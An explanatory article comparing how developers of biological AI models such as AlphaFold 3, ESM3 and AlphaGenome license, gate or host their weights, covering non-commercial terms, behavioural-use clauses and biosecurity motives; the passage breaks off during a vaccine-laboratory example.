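# Restrictive licences and gated access for biological AI model weights

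## Biological AI models and the ways their weights are released

A biological AI model is an artificial intelligence system trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences, molecular structures or genomes, to predict or design biological molecules. Drug companies and academic laboratories use these models to look for medicines, interpret mutations and design proteins that do not occur in nature. Some developers let anyone download their models and use them for any purpose. Others bar companies from using them, forbid certain uses such as weapons development, or give them only to people who apply. A few developers do not release their models.

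The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its third version also handles proteins bound to other molecules, such as drugs. ESM is a family of protein language models, which learn patterns from billions of natural protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can then compare or design proteins. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, works on DNA and can flag mutations likely to cause disease or write new genetic sequences. Specialised models like these are usually smaller than the large language models behind chatbots, which makes them easier to train, share and modify, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute.

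### What a download gives away

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and the matching code can run, copy or further train the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights are publicly available, and treats such releases as irreversible.

When a developer hosts a model, the model runs on the developer's computers and every request passes through them. The developer can therefore monitor use, limit requests, close accounts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on frontier AI in general, lists these controls and points out that a developer loses all of them over any copy that somebody downloads. The new holder can fine-tune the copy (train it further on their own data), remove its safety mechanisms or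 pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

Downloading a model is valuable largely because a laboratory can then run it privately, adapt it to an unusual problem and check other people's results without asking anyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists broader access, customisation and local use alongside the inability to withdraw access or monitor use. A developer probably cannot offer those benefits in full without giving up the ability to withdraw access and monitor use.

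According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* anniversary article, a year after Evo 2's release users had downloaded it more than 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Many of those downloads may be repeats by the same users, but Arc could not recall the copies.

A chatbot can learn to decline dangerous questions because a question usually hints at what the person wants, whereas a protein model receives a sequence and returns a structure or another sequence, with nothing to reveal the user's purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that biological models cannot refuse requests and that most of the safety must therefore come from controls outside the model. Once a model has been downloaded, the main outside controls left to the developer are the terms of its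 release and any checks made before the download.

Those terms can give a developer powers that it cannot exercise in practice. AlphaGenome is a Google DeepMind model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows Google to end a user's right to the weights at any time, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves a right to restrict use of the weights directly, but only "to the extent feasible".

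### Code, weights, data and outputs

A developer releases a model as several separate parts and can put different terms on each, so the model may not have a single licence.

AlphaFold 3's code, weights and reference databases come under different terms. According to the README of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repository, the source code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the notices. The weights have their own terms of use, and a person may use them only if they came directly from Google. Before making a prediction, the package searches reference databases for related sequences and structures, and each database has its own licence. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures, is free of all copyright restrictions, while UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences,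 requires attribution.

A company may thus use the code and both of those databases freely but still be unable to run AlphaFold 3, because the code can't make predictions without the weights. Boston University tells researchers that the software is installed on its computing cluster but that each user must obtain the weights from Google. The terms for each part can also change separately. Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form still lists an older Creative Commons licence for the code, which bars commercial use, although the repository has since moved to Apache 2.0.

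Other developers also release code and weights on different terms, so "open source" in an announcement may refer only to the code. Generate:Biomedicines, an American drug-design company, released its protein-design model Chroma in November 2023 with open-source code and offered the weights free to academic researchers (Generate:Biomedicines, 2023). According to the README of Generate:Biomedicines' *Chroma*, the offer also covers non-profit organisations, downloading the weights requires a personal key, and everyone else should contact the company's licensing office.

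Developers of restricted models are least likely to need a licence for the training data, because they can decline to publish it. Arc did publish the training data for Evo 2, along with the weights and the code for training and running the model, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Someone with enough computing power could use these to rebuild the model from scratch.

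Licence terms can also cover a model's outputs, meaning the predictions or designs it produces. Google does not claim ownership of what users generate with AlphaGenome, but it restricts how those outputs are used. Anyone who publishes a prediction must attach a notice that binds readers to a separate set of output terms. Users may not train other machine learning models on the predictions unless the terms expressly allow it, and a new model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to imitate it counts as a derivative, subject to the same conditions as the weights. These obligations can apply to people who have never used the model, for example when they obtain its predictions from a table in a journal article's supplement.

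### From permissive licences to no release

ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on it, are among the more openly released models. The non-profit research organisation Biohub released them in May 2026. Both are under the permissive MIT licence, and the repository for Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* links to the weights on Hugging Face. Biohub also asks users to follow an acceptable use policy. The open version of ESM3, an earlier model in the family, was long the standard example of restricted weights, but it is now under the MIT licence too, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

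A non-commercial licence allows use, copying or modification only for purposes that it defines as non-commercial. Google DeepMind releases the AlphaGenome weights under such a licence, free of charge to individuals, universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies, with an exception for journalism. Eligibility depends on the user as well as the purpose, so a company may not use AlphaGenome even for a project from which it expects no money.

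A behavioural-use clause instead forbids named uses, whoever the user is. Google's TxGemma, a language model fine-tuned for developing therapies, has such a clause in its terms. It is a borderline case of a biological model because it began as a general language model, but its weights are open and its subject is biology and chemistry. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* incorporate the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans dangerous, illegal and malicious activities and also covers models that other people derive from Google's.

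Gated access means that users must identify themselves, accept terms or obtain approval before they can download the weights. Applicants for the AlphaFold 3 weights fill in a form, and Google decides at its sole discretion, usually within two or three business days. The requirements for TxGemma are much lighter. Users log in to Hugging Face and accept the conditions, and their requests are granted immediately, according to Google's *TxGemma model card*. This process records who agreed to which terms, but nobody assesses the applicant.

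With API access, the user sends requests to the developer's servers and never receives the weights. AlphaFold Server, a website where anyone may run AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial purposes, also keeps the weights on the developer's side, although it is not an API in the strict sense of an interface for other programs. It supports fewer kinds of small molecule than the downloadable version. Hosting a model also allows the developer to screen requests. Biohub's platform restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for wider access. Biohub describes these guardrails as a feature of the platform, and they do not apply to someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own machine.

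The most closed developers publish only their results. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced its IsoDDE system in February 2026 with a 27-page technical report that gives little idea of how to reproduce it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

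These options overlap in practice. AlphaFold 3's weights are both gated and limited to non-commercial use. AlphaGenome's non-commercial terms include a ban on dangerous activities of the kind found in behavioural-use licences. It is therefore hard to infer the reason for a restriction from its form.

### Revenue and misuse

Developers restrict their models mainly to protect revenue and to reduce misuse. Both reasons stem from what the models can now do. Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. The search took days instead of the months or years it used to take. Such results are very valuable to drug companies.

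The commercial motive is clearest at Isomorphic Labs, whose agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions of pounds. This motive also influenced the release of AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic was already using for drug discovery. In 2024 Google DeepMind at first offered the model only through a web server. It said this struck the right balance between allowing access for research and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

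*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, found no statement from DeepMind that gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access to the model. The closest it found was a remark that DeepMind had consulted 50 experts about the model's capabilities and possible risks. DeepMind had given such a reason before, when it published AlphaMissense, a model that helps to identify the genetic causes of rare diseases, and withheld parts of it to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Safety may still have influenced the decision about AlphaFold 3, but the reason on record is commercial.

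The second motive arises because knowing how to make a protein that does something useful in the body also means knowing, to some degree, how to make one that does harm. Biosecurity experts fear that someone could use AI to design and release a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A RAND report of August 2026, covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), treats the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable and sets out nine strategies against it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks. It argues that AI will draw more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety procedures.

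The scientists who build these tools share some of this concern. In March 2024 Rosetta Commons (2024), an association of protein-modelling laboratories, reported that 154 scientists from 28 countries had signed a voluntary commitment to the responsible development of AI for the life sciences. The commitment also argues for openness. Concern about misuse does not always lead to restriction. Biohub, for example, assessed the biosecurity risks of ESMC and ESMFold2 before release, considered existing open tools that were comparable, and published the weights. This approach resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A developer who reasons this way will find it harder to justify restriction each time someone else releases a similar model. Developers can also leave hazardous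 data out of training, as Arc did with Evo 2.

### The older custom: Rosetta and MODELLER

Computational biologists were used to software that was free for academics and expensive for companies long before anyone worried about the misuse of protein models. Rosetta, a suite of programs for predicting and designing protein structures, began in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, and more than 100 institutions now contribute to it. It is free for non-profit users, while companies pay an annual fee. UW CoMotion, the university's commercialisation office, reports over 300 current commercial licensees on its page *Direct-to-user licensing*. According to its *Rosetta* product page, the fee depends on how many people a company employs worldwide, not how many use the software, and the university does not negotiate the wording of the licence. The fees fund conferences, interns,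 small grants, user support and software testing.

Rosetta Commons' *Rosetta Software Non-Commercial License Agreement* gives free use to employees of universities, non-profit research institutions and government laboratories, except when they do contract research whose intellectual property will belong to a company. Users may modify the software but may not distribute it, except for copies on the platform that hosts the official version. The other conditions cover notices, patents, credit and liability, and none of them forbids harmful use. An older version, preserved on Harvard Medical School's *Rosetta License* page, already set terms on outputs by requiring users to make their results available to other academics for non-profit research.

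MODELLER, from Andrej Sali's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, builds a model of a protein from the known structures of its relatives. The program runs only with a licence key, which users receive after accepting Sali Lab's *Academic End-User Software License Agreement for MODELLER*. Only academic non-profit institutions get it free. According to Sali Lab's *Non-academic use* page, companies and government research laboratories must go to the software vendor BIOVIA. Government laboratories count as non-commercial under Rosetta's terms, and the field has never agreed on one meaning of "non-commercial".

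Rosetta Commons, where the custom was strongest, has begun to loosen it. In March 2024 it moved the Rosetta code to a public repository and stopped requiring academics to sign up for a licence, though it kept the ban on redistribution. Several of its newer AI tools, including the structure predictor RF3 and the design model RFdiffusion3, have permissive licences that let companies use them free. Its *Software Download* page still lists the original Rosetta and the earlier RoseTTAFold as paid products for commercial users. OMSF's *Open Rosetta by Rosetta Commons* describes a project to make the rest open source and find a new way to fund the community.

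## Non-commercial licences

The Rosetta and MODELLER licences depend mainly on where the user works. Many AI developers have instead taken their definition of non-commercial use from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that writes standard licences for text, images and data. Its Attribution-NonCommercial licence (CC BY-NC) lets anyone copy, share and adapt a work as long as they credit its creator and use it non-commercially. The licence defines non-commercial use as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

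This definition depends on the purpose of the use, not the type of user. A company can meet it by using a model to teach schoolchildren, while a university that sells predictions can breach it. The word "primarily" leaves some room for work with a minor commercial side. But users have to judge their own purposes, which are often mixed in biology. For example, a laboratory may study a protein out of curiosity and two years later patent a molecule that binds to it.

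Other definitions depend on who does the work or pays for it. Arc Institute chose one of these for State, its model of how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Under the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, research does not count as non-commercial if a commercial entity carries it out or sponsors it. A laboratory can apply this test easily because it knows who funds its work, but the test also excludes company-funded research that has no commercial aim, even at a university.

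### AlphaFold 2's change of licence

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 with its code under Apache 2.0 and its weights (also called parameters) under CC BY-NC. Companies could study and modify the code, but they could not use the trained model to look for drugs. In early 2022 Google DeepMind moved the weights to CC BY, which requires credit but permits commercial use. Companies could then run AlphaFold 2 on their own computers, which kept their sequences private, without paying to train a model themselves. Meanwhile, outside researchers were building OpenFold, a reimplementation with a permissive licence. Google DeepMind returned to non-commercial terms for the weights of AlphaFold 3.

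### From ESM-2 to ESM3

The ESM family went from a permissive licence to a non-commercial one and back. Meta released ESM-2 in 2022 under the MIT licence, which let anyone use the model commercially, sell its predictions or train another model on them. The only condition was that copies of the software include the copyright notice.

Members of the Meta team then founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which launched ESM3 in June 2024. Users can specify parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*, the company had raised more than $142 million in its first funding round from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm. Those investors presumably expected a return, so EvolutionaryScale, unlike Meta's researchers, had a reason to charge companies.

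The largest ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only the smallest, which has 1.4 billion, and let people apply to use the larger ones through Forge, its API.

EvolutionaryScale first licensed the small ESM3 model under its non-commercial *Community License Agreement*. In December 2024 the company replaced this with the Cambrian Non-Commercial License Agreement, named after ESM Cambrian (ESM C), a second family of models released at the same time. According to the README in *azton/esm*, a copy of the company's code repository, the new licence is largely based on the old one, but it removes a ban on drug development, adds a rule about naming, and allows users to train models on ESM3's outputs.

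### What the two ESM3 licences allowed

The Community License defined non-commercial use by both purpose and user. It limited everyone to non-commercial purposes and banned any use by, for or on behalf of a "commercial entity", meaning any entity engaged in any activity aimed at commercial advantage. Universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes and government bodies did not count as commercial entities.

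The ESM3 licence defines a non-commercial purpose similarly to Creative Commons, but more strictly. EvolutionaryScale left out the word "primarily" and added that a use must not help to develop any product or service offered for a fee. A project that is mostly scientific but also helps somebody develop such a product might therefore be allowed under CC BY-NC but not under the ESM3 licence.

The two licences may also have treated people without an employer differently. The first version of the download page for EvolutionaryScale's *esm3-sm-open-v1* offered the model to "individuals" as well as non-commercial organisations. The later summary, on a page that Biohub now runs, offered it to users at non-commercial organisations. A retired biochemist working at home would have qualified under the first wording but perhaps not under the second.

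The Community License barred everyone, including academics, from using ESM3 or its outputs to discover or develop a drug, identify a biological target, choose a drug candidate or improve a promising molecule. A university group could have breached the licence by using the model to look for the protein behind a disease, even with no company involved. Academic biologists do a lot of this work, and the README describes ESM3 as a model for designing proteins "for therapeutic and many other applications". EvolutionaryScale later said it had changed the terms to remove "potential gray areas and points of friction" for researchers.

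Both licences put conditions on what users made with the model, whereas the MIT licence on ESM-2 had none. The Community License defined outputs as anything obtained from the model, directly or indirectly, including protein sequences, predicted structures and the "structure tokens" in which ESM3 encodes a protein's shape. The same limits applied to modified outputs, so if a scientist designed an enzyme with ESM3 and then changed several of its amino acids in the laboratory, the result was still for non-commercial use only. Providing outputs as a service did not count as non-commercial, and the clause had no exception for free services, so an academic who put ESM3 on a public website could have broken the terms without charging anyone.

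The rules on training other models changed the most. EvolutionaryScale at first prohibited using ESM3's outputs to train any other large language model, any technology for predicting protein structures, or any similar third-party model, even for non-commercial research. Users could train only ESM3 and models derived from it on those outputs.

The Cambrian licence allowed this training but treated the resulting model as a derivative of ESM3. The README tells users to release such models under the same licence and under the ESM name. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Open License Agreement*, a companion licence for one of the ESM C models, defines derivatives to include any AI model that someone makes available after creating, training, fine-tuning or otherwise improving it with the original model or its outputs. The arrangement resembles the "share-alike" rule in some open-source licences, except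 that the ban on commercial use also passes to each new model, so an academic group could publish a useful predictor that no company was allowed to run.

The ESM3 licence let users share copies of the model, modified or not, for non-commercial purposes, as long as they included the licence and marked the files they had changed. They also had to display "Built with ESM" and put "ESM" in the titles of derivative works. These redistribution terms were more open than those for Rosetta or AlphaFold 3.

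EvolutionaryScale gave itself little power to end the first licence. The agreement had no general termination clause, although the company could amend it and a user who sued over patents in the model would lose the patent licence. The summary of the Cambrian Non-Commercial licence on the download page does not mention termination. Under the Cambrian Open licence, EvolutionaryScale may terminate the agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model. The user also appears to have to delete outputs and anything derived from them, because the licence defines these as part of the model's intellectual property. A laboratory that broke the attribution rule could in theory lose its protein designs as well as the software. By contrast, InstaDeep, an AI company owned by the drug maker BioNTech, makes the non-commercial licence for its models irrevocable.

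### The ESM C models

ESM C turns a protein sequence into a numerical representation that other programs can use, for example to predict the effect of a mutation. Unlike ESM3, it does not generate proteins. EvolutionaryScale trained it in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, and made each available on different terms.

| Model | Terms in December 2024 | Terms in late 2026 |
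|---|---|---|
| ESM C 300M | Cambrian Open licence, commercial use allowed | MIT |
| ESM C 600M | Cambrian Non-Commercial licence | MIT |
| ESM C 6B | Hosted access only, free for non-commercial use and paid for companies | MIT |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | Cambrian Non-Commercial licence | MIT |
| Larger ESM3 models | Hosted access only | Hosted access only |

The terms became stricter as the models became more capable. According to the README, the 300M model performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The 600M model, which EvolutionaryScale's *esmc-600m-2024-12* page lists under the non-commercial licence, rivals the 3-billion-parameter version and approaches the 15-billion one. The 6B model outperforms them all. A company that could not download the 600M model could therefore get similar results from ESM-2 free of charge, though with more computing power.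 It could not match the 6B model this way.

The Cambrian Open licence was less permissive than its name suggests. Companies could use the 300M model to develop products, but they had to label any drug or drug candidate that they found or improved with it as "Generated with ESM", including in public disclosures to the United States Food and Drug Administration. The naming rule and the broad definition of a derivative also applied. ESM-2's MIT licence has no comparable conditions, and a company's lawyers may well have preferred that model for this reason alone.

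Companies could pay to run the larger ESM C models through Amazon's cloud service SageMaker. The model ran on a dedicated machine inside the customer's own Amazon account. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement* set the terms, which a customer could accept without negotiating. Customers owned their outputs and could keep them after the agreement ended. They could not resell the outputs, use the models on behalf of a third party, or train a competing model.

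Academics could use the hosted models free through Forge, but EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025) granted the company a perpetual right to use and commercialise whatever users submitted. The terms also allowed the company to train its own models on users' inputs and outputs, but barred users from training similar models on the outputs.

### Harmful use and the company's reasons

The Community License restricted commercial use, drug development and the training of other models, and required users to comply with export law. It did not itself forbid harmful use. Any ban on misuse had to come from EvolutionaryScale's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), a separate document that the licence incorporated by reference. If the two conflicted, the stricter term applied, and the company could change the policy.

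EvolutionaryScale attached more explicit safety terms to its API. The Terms of Use prohibited dangerous or harmful use and required users to tell the company about any work on a "sequence of concern", a term biosecurity specialists use for sequences linked to pathogens or toxins. EvolutionaryScale could limit a user's access in response, or close the account at its own discretion.

The README says EvolutionaryScale loosened its terms in December 2024 to promote openness, help academics and make commercial use "frictionless". It does not say why the company had restricted the weights in the first place. In a separate part on its framework for responsible development, EvolutionaryScale promises to evaluate the risks of its models before release, take precautions and keep governments informed. For the small ESM3 model, the main precaution was data exclusion, which affects every user whatever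 the licence.

Comparing the free and paid agreements suggests that revenue was the reason for the restrictions. The first ESM3 licence banned drug discovery and development, identifying targets and leads, selecting drug candidates, and optimising leads. The paid agreement permits the same activities, along with engineering enzymes and other proteins. EvolutionaryScale evidently did not consider these uses dangerous, since it was willing to license them to any company that accepted its standard terms. Both agreements also ban training competing models, a ban that protects the company's market position whether or not the customer pays.

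### After the move to Biohub

In November 2025 EvolutionaryScale's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, announced that the company's team would join Biohub, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded. The move was part of a transaction with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the couple's philanthropic organisation (*Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, 2025). Alex Rives, EvolutionaryScale's co-founder and chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science.

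The licence did not change immediately. The new owner's copy of the ESM3 download page, Biohub's *esm3-sm-open-v1*, still has the Cambrian Non-Commercial terms. The larger change came with Biohub's May 2026 release, which BioPharm International (2026) reported as an open-source system for early drug discovery. It included the weights of ESM C 6B, which had previously been available only as a hosted service. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, an updated version of the original announcement, now lists all three sizes as open-weight models for academic and commercial use. Biohub updated the page's licensing information on 2 September 2026. The small ESM3 model has also moved to the MIT licence, but EvolutionaryScale's website still offers the larger ESM3 models only through the API.

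Priscilla Chan attributed the 2026 release to Biohub's belief that "open science accelerates discovery". The change of owner was probably a major reason too, since a philanthropically funded organisation does not need licence fees to repay investors.

The small ESM3 model offers the clearest comparison, because Biohub dropped its non-commercial licence without changing the safety paragraph or the list of excluded data in the model card. Biohub apparently did not think the model needed non-commercial terms to be safe. By then, however, other developers had released comparable models, so the same decision might have looked riskier in 2024.

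Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits weapons development and activities that would violate biosafety or biosecurity standards. The stated penalty is suspension or termination of access to Biohub's own services.

### Four users

These definitions no longer matter for the small ESM3 model, because the MIT licence gives all users the same rights. They still matter for State, AlphaGenome and other models with non-commercial terms. The old ESM agreements are detailed enough to show where the definitions lead to different results.

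Non-commercial licences differ on whether they cover a university laboratory funded by a drug company. Under CC BY-NC, it depends on the project. A study of how proteins fold might qualify, but a search for the sponsor's next medicine would not. The first ESM3 licence exempted universities from its definition of a commercial entity but prohibited use on behalf of one, so the laboratory would have had to decide whether its sponsored research was done on the sponsor's behalf. EvolutionaryScale's January 2025 Terms of Use for its API excluded all research funded by a commercial entity, and the State licence does too. Rosetta's rule on contract research is narrower.

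The same Terms of Use treated patenting or licensing outputs in connection with drug development as commercial. Many universities routinely patent their researchers' inventions, so even a publicly funded laboratory with no industrial sponsor could have breached the terms when its technology-transfer office applied for such a patent.

Of these licences, CC BY-NC is the most likely to allow a start-up to do unpaid research. If the start-up used a model to build a free public database of proteins from neglected tropical parasites, it could argue that the work was not primarily commercial. That argument would be harder to make for exploratory research that it hoped to turn into a product, even if it had no customers yet. The ESM3, State and AlphaGenome terms all exclude companies, regardless of how they use the results. From December 2024, the start-up could have downloaded ESM C 300M instead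 or paid for a larger model. EvolutionaryScale also offered companies a free trial of ESM3 through Forge, but they could use the outputs only for internal research.

Whether a hospital may use ESM3 under its non-commercial licence depends on who owns the hospital and what it does with the model. A private hospital run for profit is a commercial entity under the licence, even when its doctors are doing academic research, but a charitable or public hospital is not. However, a charitable hospital could not use ESM3 to help interpret a patient's mutation if it billed the patient for the test, because the model would be contributing to a service offered for a fee. A public hospital that treated patients free of charge would avoid this problem. But if it used the API, it would be subject to the Terms of Use, which state that the outputs are not validated or approved for clinical use and tell users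 not to rely on them for medical purposes.

The last user wants to cause harm and has no interest in money. This person meets the Creative Commons definition, which has no condition about harm. They also meet the definition in the first ESM3 licence, because an individual with nothing to sell is neither a commercial entity nor developing a product. Any restriction would have to come from the acceptable use policy or criminal law. The later ESM3 summary's offer was to users at non-commercial organisations, so it might have excluded this person for having no employer. But it would have excluded a harmless hobbyist for the same reason, and admitted a university employee who intended the same harm.

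## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Behavioural-use clauses apply to every user. They target people who want to cause harm but have no commercial purpose, whom a non-commercial licence can miss.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, date the first proposals for licences that forbid harmful uses to 2018. Until then, a research team that could not afford its own legal agreement often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued that developers and other stakeholders, such as the people who create the data, should decide how a system could be reused and write their decisions into a legally enforceable licence. Their sample clauses turn principles from existing AI ethics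 guidelines into conditions of use. A developer can also list unsuitable uses in a model card, the document that describes a model, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that such a list is not legally binding.

These proposals led to a family of Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. An OpenRAIL licence contains behavioural-use clauses but otherwise allows unlimited use, modification and sharing, including by companies. People in the open-source world disagree about whether it counts as open source. The OpenRAIL licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, lets users adapt the model freely but forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The terms for AlphaGenome are not OpenRAIL by this definition, because they also bar commercial use. Google's terms for TxGemma come much closer because they do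 not bar commercial use.

In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues examined 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that stated a licence. RAIL licences covered 41,700 of them (24%), second only to Apache 2.0, up from 209 (about 1%) in September 2022. Much of the growth came from a few well-known models, above all the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from other people's modified versions of them, so there were fewer separate decisions to choose a RAIL licence than there were repositories. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

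This early wording was not written for biology. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Nearly all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. One type of clause covers military weapons and nuclear proliferation, but no type mentions biological weapons, pathogens or toxins. A roboticist they interviewed had found that existing licences also lacked a term about physical damage to people or property. A protein model developer who picks a ready-made RAIL licence will probably have to add the most relevant prohibition.

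### How the restrictions pass to later users

A licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who accepts it. If that person fine-tunes the model and gives it to somebody else, the new user may never have dealt with the developer. Behavioural-use licences therefore let people share the model, or anything derived from it, only if they put the same restrictions into their own licence, and the next user must do the same. The Cambrian licences used this device, known as share-alike or copyleft, to pass on their ban on commercial use.

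Google's Health AI Developer Foundations terms set conditions for sharing modified models. For example, if a university fine-tunes TxGemma to predict which drug candidates damage the liver and publishes the new model, it must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in its own licence, tell users about them, and supply a copy of Google's terms. It must also mark the files it changed and, unless it offers the model only as a hosted service, attach a notice with a link to the terms. It may add its own conditions if they do not conflict with Google's.

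As with AlphaGenome, the terms also cover a model trained to imitate the original. But they do not treat outputs as derivatives, so if the university publishes a table of predicted liver toxicity, its readers have no obligation to Google.

NVIDIA (2025), a chipmaker that also develops biological models, requires less in its Open Model License Agreement. Anyone who redistributes the original model must include the agreement, but people who modify a model may put "additional or different license terms" on their version. NVIDIA does not require them to repeat its rules on use, so even the first derivative's licence may omit the prohibitions.

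Users who want to share Chroma's weights have to contact Generate:Biomedicines, so in principle every holder has dealt with the company directly and no chain of licences is needed. Chroma's code is under Apache 2.0, which has no behavioural-use clause.

These licences become awkward when a project depends on several models. McDuff and colleagues expect that a product built from components under different RAIL licences will most likely have to meet the strictest set of restrictions. Protein designers often combine tools. Generate:Biomedicines, for instance, checked Chroma's designs with two structure predictors, AlphaFold and ESMFold. A laboratory that uses models from several developers may have to comply with several prohibitions that cover roughly the same conduct in different words.

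### What biological releases prohibit

Google's policy for TxGemma and its other health models bans "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" and gives a long list of examples, including spam, phishing, malware, hate speech, violent extremism, instructions for making illegal substances, and sexual chatbots. The list does not include biological weapons, pathogens or toxins. Most of it would suit a general chatbot better than a model for developing medicines.

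The policy would still cover a bioweapon, because it forbids helping anyone commit any type of crime. The list is also not exhaustive, because Google's terms define "including" as "including but not limited to". But the policy never defines "dangerous". Google lists the word alongside "illegal", so it presumably covers some lawful activities, and users have to guess which.

Other parts of Google's terms protect the company more than the public. Users may not do anything that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as a medical device manufacturer, and Google may end the agreement if it reasonably decides that a regulator is likely to. Users must also cover Google's costs if their use of a model injures someone.

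InstaDeep bans illegal activities and "harmful, or malicious activities", but doesn't define any of these words. It gives more detail on infringing other people's rights, though it names only copyright.

NVIDIA's rules are narrower. NVIDIA says the licence can vary between components of BioNeMo, its platform for drug discovery and other life-science research. One BioNeMo model, Proteina-Complexa, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Its model card, *Proteina-Complexa* (2026), places it under NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement, which requires users to follow a separate page of ethics terms, *Trustworthy AI* (2024). Those terms prohibit use "for any purpose in violation of applicable law or regulation", such as illegal surveillance, illegal collection of biometric data, and illegal harassment or deception. NVIDIA also "encourages" users to take reasonable measures against harm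 to others, but does not require them to.

The Open Model License Agreement has one condition that goes beyond the law. A user who disables a model's safety guardrail without adding a similar one suited to their purpose automatically loses the right to use the model. This may have little effect on Proteina-Complexa, since NVIDIA's *Safety & Security Subcard* for the model does not mention any guardrail. Its "Use Case Restrictions" entry only refers readers to the licence. The model card also says NVIDIA would release the model on GitHub under Apache 2.0. A person who took it on those terms would avoid the ethics page and the guardrail rule without breaking any agreement.

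NVIDIA has since written a licence with neither condition. In its Open Model Agreement of April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) grants irrevocable rights, which end only if the user brings certain patent or copyright lawsuits. The only remaining rule about use is that users must obey export, trade and sanctions law. A user who committed a crime with a model under this agreement would apparently keep their licence. However, in a software licence from May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) still requires customers to follow its ethics terms.

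The most specific prohibition is in Biohub's acceptable use policy for its services. It forbids weapons research and breaches of biosafety or biosecurity standards. Users also may not "identify or reconstruct sequences of concern or restricted biological agents", try to get around safety controls, or test the safeguards for a purpose that could enable misuse. The policy also covers combining the outputs with other tools for a prohibited purpose, which matters because a single model is rarely enough for a whole design project. Although Biohub wrote the policy for biologists, it does not specify which sequences are of concern or whose standards apply. The MIT licence on Biohub's downloadable weights contains none of these rules.

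Generate:Biomedicines' public summary of its terms for Chroma covers only who may use the weights and whom to ask for wider rights. Any ban on harmful use would have to be in the Chroma Parameters License, which users must accept before they download the weights. The company's *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) commits it to responsible stewardship of AI and acknowledges the potential value of clear regulation, but these statements place no duty on people who download Chroma.

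### A vaccine laboratory

The vague wording matters most for dual-use research, whose results could help or harm people. For example, a university laboratory with the necessary permits and containment facilities might be developing a vaccine against a deadly virus. To choose a vaccine target, the researchers want to predict how mutations would change the virus's surface protein and which changes would let it escape human antibodies. Someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous could use the same predictions.

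NVIDIA's terms give the clearest answer. The research is legal, so the laboratory may use the model.

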